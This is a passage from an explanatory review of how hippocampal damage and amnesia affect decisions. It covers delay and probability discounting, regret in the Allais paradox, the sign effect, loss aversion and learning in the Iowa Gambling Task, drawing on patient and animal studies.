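The researchers offered people food, cultural outings and sporting events instead of money, with delays of a month, a year or ten years. Some options came with a picture and others only with a short description, such as "a guided tour of the Musée du Louvre". In the most important choices, participants saw a picture of the immediate option but only read about the later one. In the comparison choices, both options had pictures or both had only descriptions.

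In a pilot, 15 healthy people gave higher ratings to described options that they had imagined in more detail. They were also more likely to choose a described later option over a pictured immediate one if they had imagined the later option richly. The researchers then scanned 20 other people. The left hippocampus was more active when participants chose a described later option over a pictured immediate one, but this difference did not appear when both options had the same format. People with denser grey matter in that region also chose the described later option more often.

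These results could have a simpler explanation, because people may imagine things in more detail when they already like them. Lebreton and colleagues therefore tested 20 patients with Alzheimer's disease, which damages the hippocampus. They compared them with 14 people with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages the frontal lobes, and 20 healthy older people. The Alzheimer's patients were more impatient than the healthy group when only the earlier option had a picture, but not significantly so when both options had one. The frontotemporal patients were more impatient than the healthy group in both conditions.

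However, the overall test of whether the groups responded differently to the two conditions was not significant (p = 0.14). The researchers repeated the experiment with 15 more Alzheimer's patients and 15 healthy people, using only food and shorter delays, and this time the difference was significant. Most of the evidence for the difference therefore comes from the second experiment. The paper gives the same test statistic, 12.52, for both experiments, but a value that high would have been significant in the first one too, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong.

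The meaning of Lebreton and colleagues' result is still uncertain because no one chose between an immediate option described in writing and a later one shown in a picture. They left this combination out because it rarely arises in real life. Without it, the patients' choices could reflect a general preference for anything with a picture, perhaps because written descriptions are harder for them to use. Alzheimer's disease also damages more than episodic memory. *Neural Substrates of Semantic Prospection* compared 15 Alzheimer's patients with 20 healthy people and found that the patients were markedly impaired in both episodic and semantic future thinking. Lebreton's patients may therefore have had trouble using either kind of thinking to value the later option.

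Lebreton's findings are compatible with normal discounting in amnesia. Lebreton and colleagues think the hippocampus helps people appreciate an option they have to imagine, regardless of when it will arrive, but does not determine how much they mind waiting. K.C. did not need to imagine $2,000 to know that it was more than $1,000. He might have had more trouble choosing between a cake he could see and a dinner he could only read about.

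### How firm is the link between imagining and patience?

The cueing effect may not require thinking about the future. Remembering the past and imagining the future depend on many of the same brain regions, so recalling a pleasant memory might also make people more patient. Two earlier experiments by Lempert and colleagues suggested that it does.

Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A fragile effect*. In their first experiment, 58 students wrote about happy memories and recalled them three days later before making choices. The memories made them more patient as measured by the area under the curve but not by the discount rate k, although both measures came from the same choices. In the second experiment, recalling specific events made people no more patient than counting did. In the third, imagining future events made people more patient but recalling past ones did not. Duff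 and colleagues concluded that the effect requires imagining a specific future event.

This conclusion counts against the idea that general knowledge can have the same effect, but doesn't rule it out. The healthy people in the 2016 Boston experiments thought about particular things to buy with the reward they were offered. Thinking about the future in general terms may have less effect because it doesn't involve a specific use for the money.

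By contrast, in a 2019 experiment, Ciaramelli and colleagues randomly assigned 250 people to imagine the future, remember the past, imagine a different present or pay attention to their actual surroundings, and then asked them to choose between rewards. The four groups' choices did not differ overall. But among the 88 people who gave at least one event the highest rating for vividness, each of the three groups that imagined or remembered events was more patient than the group that paid attention to their surroundings. The researchers examined this subgroup partly because the main comparison had found no difference, and selecting people by vividness removed the benefit of random assignment. Participants had no reminder of the event while they chose, which may explain why imagining the future had no overall effect.

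Good visualisers are not necessarily more patient either. Parthasarathi, McConnell and Luery found in *The Vivid Present* that better visualisers discounted future rewards more steeply, perhaps because a good imagination makes immediate rewards more tempting too. Prompts to imagine the future may also work only for certain kinds of choice. In *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025), health economists reported that imagining the future did not significantly change people's time preferences for years of life.

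*Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* (Dubois, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers Alzheimer's disease, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. People with each condition tend to discount steeply and to imagine the future poorly, but researchers have mostly measured the two in different people. The review found only one study of Alzheimer's disease that measured both, in which poor imagining was associated with steep discounting in a group of 40 patients. It found no such study of depression.

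In depression, trouble imagining the future and impatience could occur together for another reason. Depressed people imagine fewer good future events than others do, but they imagine bad ones just as readily. Those who feel more hopeless also discount future rewards more steeply. Their impatience may come from expecting little good from the future, however well they can picture it.

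## What happens when the wait and the reward are real?

Amnesic patients discount hypothetical money normally, but rats with hippocampal damage, which have to wait for real food, often choose abnormally. This difference may come from the experiments rather than the species. Lukinova and colleagues point out that animal experiments also use much shorter waits than human ones.

### What animals with hippocampal damage choose

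In most of the animal experiments, hippocampal damage makes rats more impulsive. Cheung and Cardinal (2005), in *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, gave rats two levers. One delivered a single food pellet at once, and the other four pellets after a wait that rose from 0 to 60 seconds during the session. Trials began every 100 seconds whichever lever the rat pressed, so taking the single pellet saved no time. Twelve rats with hippocampal lesions chose the four pellets less often than seven rats that had surgery without the damage. The lesioned rats still preferred more food, because when the researchers removed the waits for several sessions, they took the four pellets more than 94% of the time, just as the others did.

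Mariano, Bannerman and colleagues (2009) reported a similar result in *Impulsive choice in hippocampal but not orbitofrontal cortex-lesioned rats*. Their rats chose between two pellets immediately in one arm of a maze and ten pellets after ten seconds in the other. Rats with hippocampal lesions took the two pellets more often than healthy rats did. But when both arms had a ten-second wait, the lesioned rats went back to choosing the ten pellets on most trials, so they had not forgotten which arm held more. Mariano and colleagues suggest that these rats may overestimate how much time has passed while they wait.

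In *Hippocampus, delay discounting, and vicarious trial-and-error*, Bett, Murdoch and colleagues (2015) let each rat adjust its wait for a larger reward. The wait for three pellets grew by a second whenever a rat chose that arm twice running, and shrank by a second whenever it chose the one-pellet arm. Eight lesioned rats and six healthy ones settled on similar waits, but the lesioned rats took longer to do so. By the thirtieth trial they were still sampling both arms about 32% of the time, against 8% for the healthy rats. When the researchers began changing the size of the larger reward between sessions, the lesioned rats accepted shorter waits than healthy rats for two, three or four pellets, though not for five. They had waited a normal time for three pellets when the reward was always three, which suggests that they had trouble learning each session's conditions rather than a fixed dislike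 of waiting.

In one experiment, altering the hippocampus made mice more willing to wait for a larger reward. In *The hippocampus encodes delay and value information during delay-discounting decision making*, Masuda, Sano and colleagues (2020) studied mice that lacked NMDA receptors in the hippocampus. These receptors help the connections between neurons to change during learning. The mice chose between one pellet immediately and four pellets after a wait of up to 40 seconds. Ordinary mice chose the four pellets less often as the wait grew, but the altered mice chose them significantly more often than ordinary mice at every wait of five seconds or more. Masuda and colleagues note that rats with hippocampal lesions do the reverse, and suggest that removing a receptor may affect the wider network differently from destroying the tissue.

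The animal experiments therefore give good reason to expect that people with hippocampal damage would choose abnormally if they had to live through the wait, but the experiments don't show whether these people would choose the delayed reward more or less often.

### The photograph task

Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues tested this in *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced* (2023), with seven amnesic patients and 16 healthy people. Food is a weak incentive for people who are not hungry, so the researchers used attractive photographs of landscapes and wildlife. On each trial, participants could see a photograph immediately with black lines across it, or wait 1 to 25 seconds to see all of it. The lines left 13% to 100% of the photograph visible. Before choosing, participants saw the pattern of lines and a loading bar representing the wait,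 but not the photograph. If they chose to wait, they watched the bar fill. Either way, they then saw the photograph for five seconds.

As in the money studies, the computer adjusted the immediate option after each choice to find the person's indifference points. For example, someone might value 70% of a photograph now as much as all of it in ten seconds. Choosing the immediate option did not shorten the session, because every five trials a screen labelled "Processing Data" made participants sit through any waiting time they had avoided. In a separate session, the same people made hypothetical choices between a smaller amount of money now and $100 after a delay of one day to ten years.

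The patients' answers about money did not differ significantly from those of the healthy group. In the photograph task, healthy people settled for more heavily covered photographs as the wait grew. The patients' choices changed much less, and they often went on choosing the whole photograph when the wait was long. Thirteen of the 16 healthy people had curves that crossed the halfway point of the reward range at a wait of between 1 and 25 seconds, compared with only two of the seven patients. A significant difference in one task and a non-significant one in the other would not have been enough to show that the tasks differed, so Patt and colleagues also tested this directly. They found that the gap between the groups differed from one task to the other (p < 0.001).

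### Patience and sensitivity to delay

Patt and colleagues described the participants' choices with a logistic function:

SV = M / (1 + exp(a(log T − b)))

SV is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now, M is its full value, T is the wait, and log is the natural logarithm. The parameter b determines the wait at which the reward loses half its value. When log T equals b, the exponent is 0 and exp(0) is 1, so SV is M/2. The parameter a determines how sharply the value falls around that point.

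The hyperbola from the money studies is the special case where a is 1. Then exp(log T − b) equals T × exp(−b), and writing k for exp(−b) gives SV = M / (1 + kT), where k is the discount rate.

Suppose two people both have a b of log 10, so each values a photograph ten seconds away at half its full value. One has an a of 1 and the other an a of 0.3. The table shows what the photograph is worth to each of them, as a fraction of its full value.

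| Wait | a = 1 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 10 seconds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 seconds | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Between 1 and 25 seconds, the photograph loses 0.62 of its full value for the first person but only 0.23 for the second. The second person is more willing to wait 25 seconds but less willing to wait one second, so neither is more patient at both delays. In the photograph task, the average fitted value of a was about 9.6 for healthy people and 3.4 for the patients. Both curves were much steeper than those in the example, but the patients' slope was still about a third of the healthy people's, as in the example.

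A person can also be more patient without being less sensitive to delay. Someone with an a of 1 and a b of log 100 would value the photograph at 0.99 after one second, 0.91 after ten and 0.80 after 25. This person's curve would not reach half value within the tested range either, so the count of two patients in seven could reflect either insensitivity or patience. The fitted slopes are better evidence of insensitivity, but a slope is hard to measure if most of the fall in value would come after the longest wait tested.

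Patt and colleagues acknowledge that longer waits might have shown that the patients were merely more patient. They think this unlikely because hippocampal lesions have made animals less willing to wait in several experiments. But they also compare their patients to Masuda's mice, which were more willing to wait, so the animal evidence is inconclusive. The patients' normal answers about money do not rule out greater patience either. In *Temporal discounting when outcomes are experienced in the moment*, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2021) found that people's discounting of photographs was not correlated with their discounting of hypothetical money, so a person could be unusually patient about photographs but not about money.

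### Why did longer waits matter less to the patients?

The evidence is against a faulty sense of time as the explanation. Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015), in *Does the Hippocampus Keep Track of Time?*, showed nature films to eight amnesic patients. Judging by their test scores, the eight included most of the patients in the photograph study. After each film, the patients chose which of two durations was correct. For films of up to 90 seconds they were right 81% of the time, against 80% for healthy people. They did worse only with films of more than four minutes, at 64% against 80%. The longest wait in the photograph task was 25 seconds, and the loading bar made it visible. If the patients had overestimated time, as Mariano and colleagues suspect their rats did, they should also have waited less often.

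The patients also seemed to enjoy the photographs normally. When they rated photographs without having to wait, they preferred the clearer ones about as strongly as healthy people did. They could apparently judge both the wait and the reward, but did not weigh one against the other in the usual way.

Patt and colleagues therefore suspect a failure of binding, the joining of separate pieces of information into one memory. To judge whether a photograph is worth a ten-second wait, a person may have to combine how the wait felt with how much they enjoyed the result. An experiment with pinwheels gives this idea some support. Palombo, Reid and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Medial Temporal Lobe Is Necessary for Remembering Durations*, asked eight amnesic patients whether a pinwheel had spun for the same time on two occasions. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the patients scored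 0.43 for short spins and 0.67 for longer ones, close to the healthy group's 0.45 and 0.62. When two pinwheels spun one after the other and the patients had to compare the timing of the whole sequence, they scored only 0.29, while the healthy group scored 0.56. The patients could remember a duration but had trouble when it was part of a sequence. However, most of the spins in the sequences lasted about a second or less, and the experiment offered no rewards.

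Recordings from mice also fit the binding explanation. In ordinary mice, Masuda and colleagues found hippocampal neurons whose activity during the wait depended on how long the wait was, where in the maze it took place and how much food would follow. In the mice without the receptors, this activity was less closely tied to the length of the wait.

Healthy people may also recall earlier trials as they choose and revise their view of whether waiting is worthwhile. Patients who could not recall those trials would be unable to do this. Such learning should have changed people's choices as the task went on, but Patt and colleagues found no systematic change between the first and second halves in either group. They caution that comparing halves may be too crude to detect gradual learning, and people may already have learned most of what they needed during the practice trials.

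A more mundane explanation is that the patients forgot the instructions. This was a real risk, since the researchers had to retest three patients whose first answers were of doubtful validity. But pictures of both options stayed on the screen, and everyone had 12 practice trials. Some kinds of forgetting would also have had the opposite effect, since a patient who forgot being told that choices would not affect the length of the session would have had more reason to avoid waiting. Still, the patients' normal answers in the money task do not prove that they kept the rules of the photograph task in mind. Those rules were unfamiliar, whereas anyone who has handled money can understand a choice between $60 now and $100 in a month.

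Lapses of attention are harder to rule out. Each task included 16 checks in which one option was plainly better, such as seeing the whole photograph now rather than later. In the photograph task, patients made 2.57 errors on average and healthy people made 1.00. In the money task, the averages were 0.86 and 0.12. Patt and colleagues argue that lapses cannot explain a difference confined to one task, because the gap in errors between the groups did not differ significantly between tasks. But the gap was about twice as large for photographs, and with seven patients, a non-significant result is weak evidence that the gaps were equal. Careless answers could flatten a curve because they don't depend on the wait, but they should also make a person's indifference points differ between the two halves of a task. The patients' points were only slightly more variable than healthy people's, and to a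 similar extent in both tasks, so lapses probably account for some of the flattening but not most of it.

The brain damage varied too. The hippocampus was the only region damaged in all the patients with usable scans. One patient's scan had also shown signs of damage in the insula, and insula damage has made people more willing to wait in choices about money.

The two tasks differed in the reward and the length of the wait, as well as in whether people experienced the outcomes. One offered photographs after a few seconds and the other offered money after days or years. The patients might have trouble with short waits, with unfamiliar rewards or with outcomes they live through, and the experiment cannot separate these possibilities. Asking them hypothetical questions about waiting a few seconds for photographs could help. If they answered normally, the experience itself would be the likelier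 cause of their unusual choices.

### Is waiting more often a sign of prudence?

Someone who keeps choosing the larger, later reward may look admirably self-controlled. In the photograph task, waiting was even the better policy in one respect, because the session's length and the number of photographs were the same whatever people chose. A person who always waited saw every photograph in full and lost no time overall.

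But prudence involves weighing a reward against the wait for it, and the patients' choices changed relatively little when the wait grew longer. A person who will wait 25 seconds almost as readily as two for a slightly clearer picture may be giving the wait too little weight. Masuda and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their mice, whose persistence they think could be compulsive. The patients were also not unusually willing to wait for money, so there is no sign that their brain damage had made them more far-sighted in general.

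Patt and colleagues suggest that the same problem could make one individual look patient and another impulsive. If hippocampal damage makes it hard to combine the size of a reward with the wait for it, a person or animal may neglect whichever is less noticeable. The black lines in the photograph task were very noticeable, so the patients may have attended to how much they would see and neglected the wait. A lesioned rat in a maze may instead neglect the amount of food and prefer whichever arm provides it sooner. This would reconcile the conflicting results, but nobody measured which feature was more noticeable, so the account could have explained either outcome. Researchers could test it by making the wait more noticeable than the lines. The patients should then choose the covered photograph more often than healthy people do.

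## Do regret, dread and risk still shape their choices?

People often choose with their future feelings in mind. Someone may turn down a bet because they expect to be angry with themselves if it loses, or pay a bill early to avoid dreading it. Several theories of choice treat these anticipated emotions as central. Some psychologists add that anticipating an emotion requires episodic future thinking, because people have to imagine losing to know how bad it would feel. If both ideas are right, people with amnesia should lack some of the habits that theorists attribute to regret and dread.

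### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a common set of choices that breaks a basic rule of decision theory. Harman (2015) gives the classic version, which has two pairs of options. In the first pair, one option is $1,000 for certain. The other is an 89% chance of $1,000, a 10% chance of $5,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second pair is an 11% chance of $1,000 or a 10% chance of $5,000. Many people take the certain $1,000 in the first pair and the chance of $5,000 in the second.

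Either choice is reasonable alone, but together they contradict expected utility theory. The theory holds that people should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. If u is the value of a sum of money and u(0) is 0, then preferring the certain $1,000 means that

u(1,000) > 0.89u(1,000) + 0.10u(5,000)

Subtracting 0.89u(1,000) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1,000) > 0.10u(5,000). Anyone for whom this is true should also prefer the 11% chance of $1,000 in the second pair.

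In the common ratio effect, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, and that should not change which option is better.

In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed that anticipated regret explains the switch. A person who gambles on the $4,000 and loses knows they could have had $3,000. When both options are long shots, the other one would probably have lost too, so there is less to regret.

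In regret theory, a person compares what the two options would have paid and gives large differences extra weight. The table uses an illustrative weight, the square of the difference in thousands of dollars. The two long shots win or lose independently.

| Choice | Which option would have paid | Chance | Difference | Chance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain, or 80% chance of $4,000 | Both | 80% | $1,000 in favour of the $4,000 option | 0.80 |
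| | Only the $3,000 option | 20% | $3,000 in favour of the $3,000 option | 1.80 |
| 25% chance of $3,000, or 20% chance of $4,000 | Both | 5% | $1,000 in favour of the $4,000 option | 0.05 |
| | Only the $3,000 option | 20% | $3,000 in favour of the $3,000 option | 1.80 |
| | Only the $4,000 option | 15% | $4,000 in favour of the $4,000 option | 2.40 |

The $3,000 option scores higher in the first comparison (1.80 to 0.80), but the $4,000 option scores higher in the second (2.45 to 1.80). Without the extra weight for large differences, the $4,000 option would score higher in both (0.80 to 0.60 and 0.65 to 0.60). Loomes and Sugden therefore predicted that people who feel neither regret nor the corresponding pleasure at having chosen well would obey expected utility theory.

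They also thought that people who do feel regret are rational to take it into account. Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox* that Allais himself was arguing about how a rational person may choose, not just describing how people behave. The usual pattern is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

### K.C.'s gambles

Craver, Cova and colleagues (2014) tested this prediction on K.C. in *An Allais Paradox Without Mental Time Travel*. K.C. and 12 healthy people imagined that they had money in stocks and a broker was offering them two investments at a time. One choice was between $10,000 for certain and a 90% chance of $15,000. The matching choice was between a 10% chance of $10,000 and a 9% chance of $15,000. Nobody learned how their investments turned out.

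K.C., who did the task twice, took the certain gain in 11 of 12 choices. When the probabilities were low, he took the likelier gain in only 6 of 12. Healthy people's preference for the likelier gain fell similarly, from 83% to 42%. With losses, K.C. and the healthy group instead preferred a gamble to a certain loss, but this preference disappeared when the probabilities were low.

The change in K.C.'s choices is more informative than his preference for guaranteed gains, because someone who cares little about the extra $5,000 could always take the safer option without violating expected utility theory. K.C.'s 6 out of 12 is also the result expected from guessing, so he may have seen little difference between a 10% and a 9% chance.

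Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers a similar explanation, that people treat an increase in probability from 90% to certainty as more important than one from 9% to 10%. This explanation does not involve emotion, and Craver and colleagues consider it the simplest available.

K.C. understood regret. He said he would be angry with himself if he gambled away money his mother had given him for clothes. But he denied imagining losses while choosing, and said he just "goes for the money". In another interview, which Craver and colleagues quote in their review of his sense of time, he could not name anything he regretted.

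The experimental paper concludes that imagining future regret does not explain the Allais pattern. The review, published the same year, describes K.C.'s choices as consistent with sensitivity to possible future regret. Both statements could be true if he took regret into account without imagining it, but his choices cannot show whether he did.

### Dreading a later loss

People discount losses as well as gains. Someone who would rather lose $100 in a year than $80 today treats the later loss as smaller. But most people discount losses less than gains, which psychologists call the sign effect. A leading explanation is that waiting for something bad is unpleasant, so people are less keen to postpone it. Waiting for something good brings both pleasure and impatience, which may largely cancel out. In 2020 the psychologists Adam Bulley and Daniel Schacter suggested that the sign effect depends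 on episodic future thinking.

Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024) expected people with amnesia to show a smaller sign effect, but the title of their paper gives the result: *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*. Six amnesic patients and 14 healthy people chose between gaining a hypothetical sum of money now and gaining a hypothetical $100 after one day to five years. In a separate session, they made similar choices about hypothetical losses.

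Both groups discounted losses less than gains, a pattern called the sign effect. Averaged over all the delays, the patients' indifference points were about $20 higher for losses than for gains, and the healthy group's were about $13 higher. The difference between the groups was not significant, but with so few people, the study could reliably detect only a very large one. There is stronger evidence that the patients had a sign effect (p = 0.03), though they had answered the questions about gains 10 to 29 months before those about losses.

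The loss task also let people pay more than $100 now to avoid losing $100 later. One patient, P4, was willing to pay up to $115, and one healthy person up to $145. Five of the six patients and five of the 14 healthy people had at least one indifference point above $100, usually by a few dollars. Patt and colleagues argue that someone following a simple rule, such as never leaving a debt unpaid, would not weigh how much extra to pay. They think the patients took dread into account through semantic future thinking, which lets a person know that they usually hate waiting for bad news without picturing any particular wait.

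But P4 is a weak example of choice without episodic memory. He scored 86 on a general memory index with a population average of 100, while the other five patients scored between 49 and 60. He also could not have a brain scan, so the researchers inferred his hippocampal damage from his cardiac arrest and his test results. And people with poor memories have a practical reason to pay at once, since they might forget a bill that falls due later. Paying $105 to settle a $100 debt could therefore reflect sensible planning instead of dread.

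The sign effect might also arise because losses matter more than gains of the same size. People discount large gains less than small ones, so they might discount losses less for the same reason. But Patt and colleagues note that people do not discount large losses less than small ones. In their data, the participants most averse to losses did not have larger sign effects.

### Unexpected caution about losses

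To measure loss aversion, Patt and colleagues asked participants to imagine a building where they were equally likely to receive $100 or pay a stated amount. They varied the amount to find the most each person would risk. The loss aversion index is 1 minus the fraction of $100 that the person would risk, so it is 0 for someone who would risk the full $100 and 1 for someone who would risk nothing.

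The patients averaged 0.67 and the healthy people 0.38, which means that on a coin flip to win $100, the patients would risk losing about $33 and the healthy people about $62. The gap is large but only just significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers had not predicted it. The patients' caution is also costly, because someone who refuses to risk losing $50 on this coin flip gives up an average gain of $25.

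Patt and colleagues offer three explanations, all of which they call speculative:

- **Stronger emotion.** People who react more strongly to losses than to gains tend to be more loss-averse, and patients with hippocampal damage have had stronger emotional reactions than healthy people in studies of moral dilemmas. But one of the six patients also had damage to the amygdala, which should have weakened this reaction, and he was as loss-averse as the others.
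- **Dislike of risk.** The patients may have been avoiding uncertainty, not losses. Patt and colleagues doubt this because an earlier case study found that a patient with hippocampal amnesia responded normally to risk.
- **The order of the question.** The possible loss always came last. If hippocampal damage makes it hard to combine several pieces of information, the patients may have given too much weight to the one they had just read. Putting the loss first would test this.

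The wording explanation is the easiest to test, and it resembles the same laboratory's account of the photograph task. If it is correct, the patients' caution is weak evidence of how they feel about losing money.

### Taking a chance on a reward

Evidence on the second explanation comes from probability discounting, the fall in a reward's value as it becomes less likely. Kwan asked the six men in the Toronto thesis to choose between a certain sum and a chance of winning $250 or $2,000, with probabilities from 90% down to 5%. Steeper discounting means greater caution. For example, someone who would accept $600 instead of a 50% chance of $2,000 discounts the chance more steeply than someone who would hold out for $900.

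All six men's willingness to gamble was within the normal range. On a scale where higher scores mean more willingness, they averaged 0.12 standard deviations above the healthy mean for $250 and 0.04 above it for $2,000. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about one person with amnesia in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour in a person with episodic amnesia*.

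But Mok got a different result with a larger group that included the same six men. The ten patients discounted unlikely rewards less steeply than 30 healthy people (p = 0.003), so they were more willing to gamble. They still responded normally to the size of the prize, becoming more cautious when it was larger. Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage were also more willing to gamble than healthy people, but the size of the prize made little difference to them. The published version, *Does ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage really increase impulsiveness* by Mok, Green and colleagues (2021), also reports greater willingness to gamble in both patient groups.

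The disagreement may come from the four patients added to Kwan's six, or from the new comparison group, which was about ten years younger on average than Kwan's. The larger sample size does not fully explain it, because if all ten patients had been slightly bolder than healthy people, Kwan's six should have averaged well above zero, and they did not.

The area under the curve, which both studies used, also gives a lot of weight to unlikely prizes. Its horizontal axis here is the odds against winning, which are 9 to 1 for a 10% chance and 19 to 1 for a 5% chance, so the range between those two chances takes up more than half of the axis. A patient who overvalued only the least likely prizes could therefore appear to be risk-seeking in general.

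If Mok is right, the Boston patients' loss aversion is unlikely to reflect a general dislike of risk. The two findings are compatible because nobody can lose money in the probability task. Someone might willingly gamble for a prize but be very reluctant to risk their own money.

Mok's result would also fit with amnesia reducing anticipated regret, since people who turn down a certain sum and then win nothing have reason to regret it. But K.C. took certain gains slightly more often than healthy people did in the Allais task. Imagining the future also seems to have little influence on this kind of choice, since Mok's prompts to imagine personal future events did not noticeably change how willing healthy people or amnesic patients were to gamble. However, the prompts were not about how losing would feel.

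### Anticipating a feeling without imagining it

The Allais and sign effect results suggest either that anticipated emotion does not produce these patterns, or that people can anticipate an emotion without imagining an episode, or both. The explanation may differ between the two patterns.

Explaining the Allais pattern by emotion is the more likely mistake. Prospect theory explains the pattern without referring to regret, and K.C. said he had not considered losing. Healthy people may not be thinking about regret in this task either.

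Dread is a better candidate for an emotion that people can anticipate from general knowledge. A distorted sense of probability cannot explain why someone would pay extra to take a loss sooner and avoid the wait. This conclusion is tentative because the clearest example among the patients is P4, whose memory was the least impaired.

Neither experiment measured emotion. McCormick and colleagues describe gambling studies in which healthy people's skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, changes before they choose a card. Researchers could measure the same thing while people with amnesia consider a delayed loss. A normal response would support the view that people with amnesia can feel dread without imagining an episode. If they showed no response but still paid to avoid the wait, knowledge or habit would be the more likely explanation.

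## Which choices need the hippocampus to retrieve or compare values?

In most of the tasks that people with amnesia performed normally, the screen showed all the amounts, odds and delays. Everyday choices often depend on information that people have to learn and remember. Someone choosing between two restaurants may have to learn from several meals how good each one is, recall those meals, and compare the restaurants. Hippocampal damage could interfere with any of these steps. People with amnesia have the most trouble learning the value of something new. They largely keep the preferences they already had, but they are slower and less consistent when they choose between familiar things.

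### Learning from wins and losses

Researchers at the University of Iowa designed the Iowa Gambling Task to study patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage. Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also bring a loss. The amounts below come from two reviews, *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* and *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*.

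| Deck | Win per card | Losses | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150 to $350, on half the cards | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, on one card in ten | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $25 to $75, on half the cards | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250, on one card in ten | +$250 |

Players have to discover these patterns themselves. Deck B is especially misleading because nine in ten of its cards pay $100. Healthy people gradually move to decks C and D. According to McCormick and colleagues, ventromedial patients tend to favour the decks with large wins and large losses, while patients with hippocampal damage tend to show no preference.

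Gutbrod, Krouzel and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-making in amnesia*, tested 11 people with amnesia and eight healthy people. Six of the patients had damage to the medial temporal lobe or the diencephalon, a deeper region that includes the thalamus. The other five had damage to the basal forebrain and orbitofrontal cortex. Nine of the 11 still chose at chance over the 100 cards. Their skin conductance responded differently to large and small losses, so they seem to have registered the losses as they happened. In healthy people, skin conductance eventually became higher before draws from bad decks than before draws from good ones, but the patients' did not. The healthy people had begun to prefer the good decks long before this difference appeared, so it probably didn't cause the preference.

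In the same year, Oliver Turnbull and Cathryn Evans reported the opposite result in SL, a man with profound amnesia after a stroke. *Emotion-based learning* (Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) describes how he played once a week for three weeks and did at least as well as healthy people each time. He could not recall earlier sessions or recognise the examiner, and the researchers had changed the pattern of rewards between sessions.

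Gutbrod's patients had to wait ten seconds between cards while the researchers measured skin conductance, but SL did not, which might have explained their different results. Gupta, Duff and colleagues (2009), in *Declarative memory is critical for sustained advantageous complex decision-making*, therefore tested five patients with hippocampal damage both with a six-second wait and without one. The patients did not learn to prefer the good decks in either version, although healthy people did in both, so the wait does not explain the conflict. Turnbull and colleagues accept that SL may be a rare case. His success shows that a person with profound amnesia can learn the task, but most of the patients tested have not.

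### Forgetful or short-sighted?

Patients could fail the Iowa task because they forget which decks have cost them money, or because they cannot imagine the future and so chase large immediate wins. Rosenbaum and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving K.C. both the Iowa task and the Toronto Gambling Task, which measures impulsiveness and risk-taking separately and does not require players to remember earlier outcomes.

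K.C. never came to prefer the good decks in the Iowa task, and he slightly favoured short-term gains. In the Toronto task he was neither impulsive nor inclined to take risks, although he could not imagine events in his own future. His slight preference for short-term gains is therefore weak evidence of short-sightedness. He more likely failed the Iowa task because he could not learn each deck's overall value from dozens of draws. This explanation rests on a single case, but it fits his normal choices about delayed and uncertain money.

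Failure on the Iowa task does not show that a player must recall particular draws. Gupta and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of declarative memory, which includes both episodic and semantic memory. Semantic memory could hold the fact that deck B loses money in the end, and people with amnesia usually have trouble learning new facts as well as remembering new events.

The Iowa task also demands more than some other learning tasks. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* notes that players must combine a deck's wins and losses into an overall judgment and disregard cards that conflict with it. Patients with hippocampal amnesia have succeeded on other complex tasks, including predicting the weather from combinations of cards.

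### Simpler tests of learning

Palombo, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal contributions to value-based learning*, asked participants to learn which of six cartoon players in patterned jumpsuits usually won a dollar. The task did not mix large and small losses. Three players won 75% of the time and the other three won 25% of the time, and each player appeared 24 times. In the last third of the task, all seven amnesic patients were at or below chance, compared with three of 16 healthy people. When the researchers reduced the number of players to four, only one of the six patients who took part did better than chance, getting 83% right.

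Amnesic patients can learn some other tasks by trial and error. In a 2013 experiment by Karin Foerde and colleagues, they did as well as healthy people at learning which flower each of four butterflies preferred, as long as they got feedback immediately. That task was also probabilistic, but nothing in it had a monetary value. Palombo and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may matter more when people learn about value. But the two tasks also differed in other ways. In the jumpsuit task, participants could be wrong about a player and then see that the player had won, which may have confused them.

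The Boston group removed this complication in a later experiment. In *Probabilistic value learning in medial temporal lobe amnesia* (2021), Palombo, Patt and colleagues asked six patients and 14 healthy people to guess whether the number hidden behind a pattern was larger or smaller than 10. A correct guess produced a picture of a dollar bill. By the last of three blocks, both groups were above chance, with the patients choosing the usually correct answer 63% of the time and the healthy people 77%. In a test without feedback straight afterwards, the patients scored 53% and the healthy people 83%. The patients had learned less than the healthy people and had trouble using what they had learned in a new format.

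Palombo and colleagues also fitted a standard model of learning to the choices. After each guess, the model updates the value of the chosen answer:

new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value)

The outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the learning rate, α, determines how much each outcome changes an answer's value. If an answer with a value of 0.5 wins, its value rises to 0.525 with an α of 0.05, the median for healthy people in the first block, but only to 0.51 with the patients' median of 0.02. The patients also chose more randomly, given the model's values. Their learning rates were not significantly lower in later blocks, and the model cannot cleanly separate slow learning from random choice.

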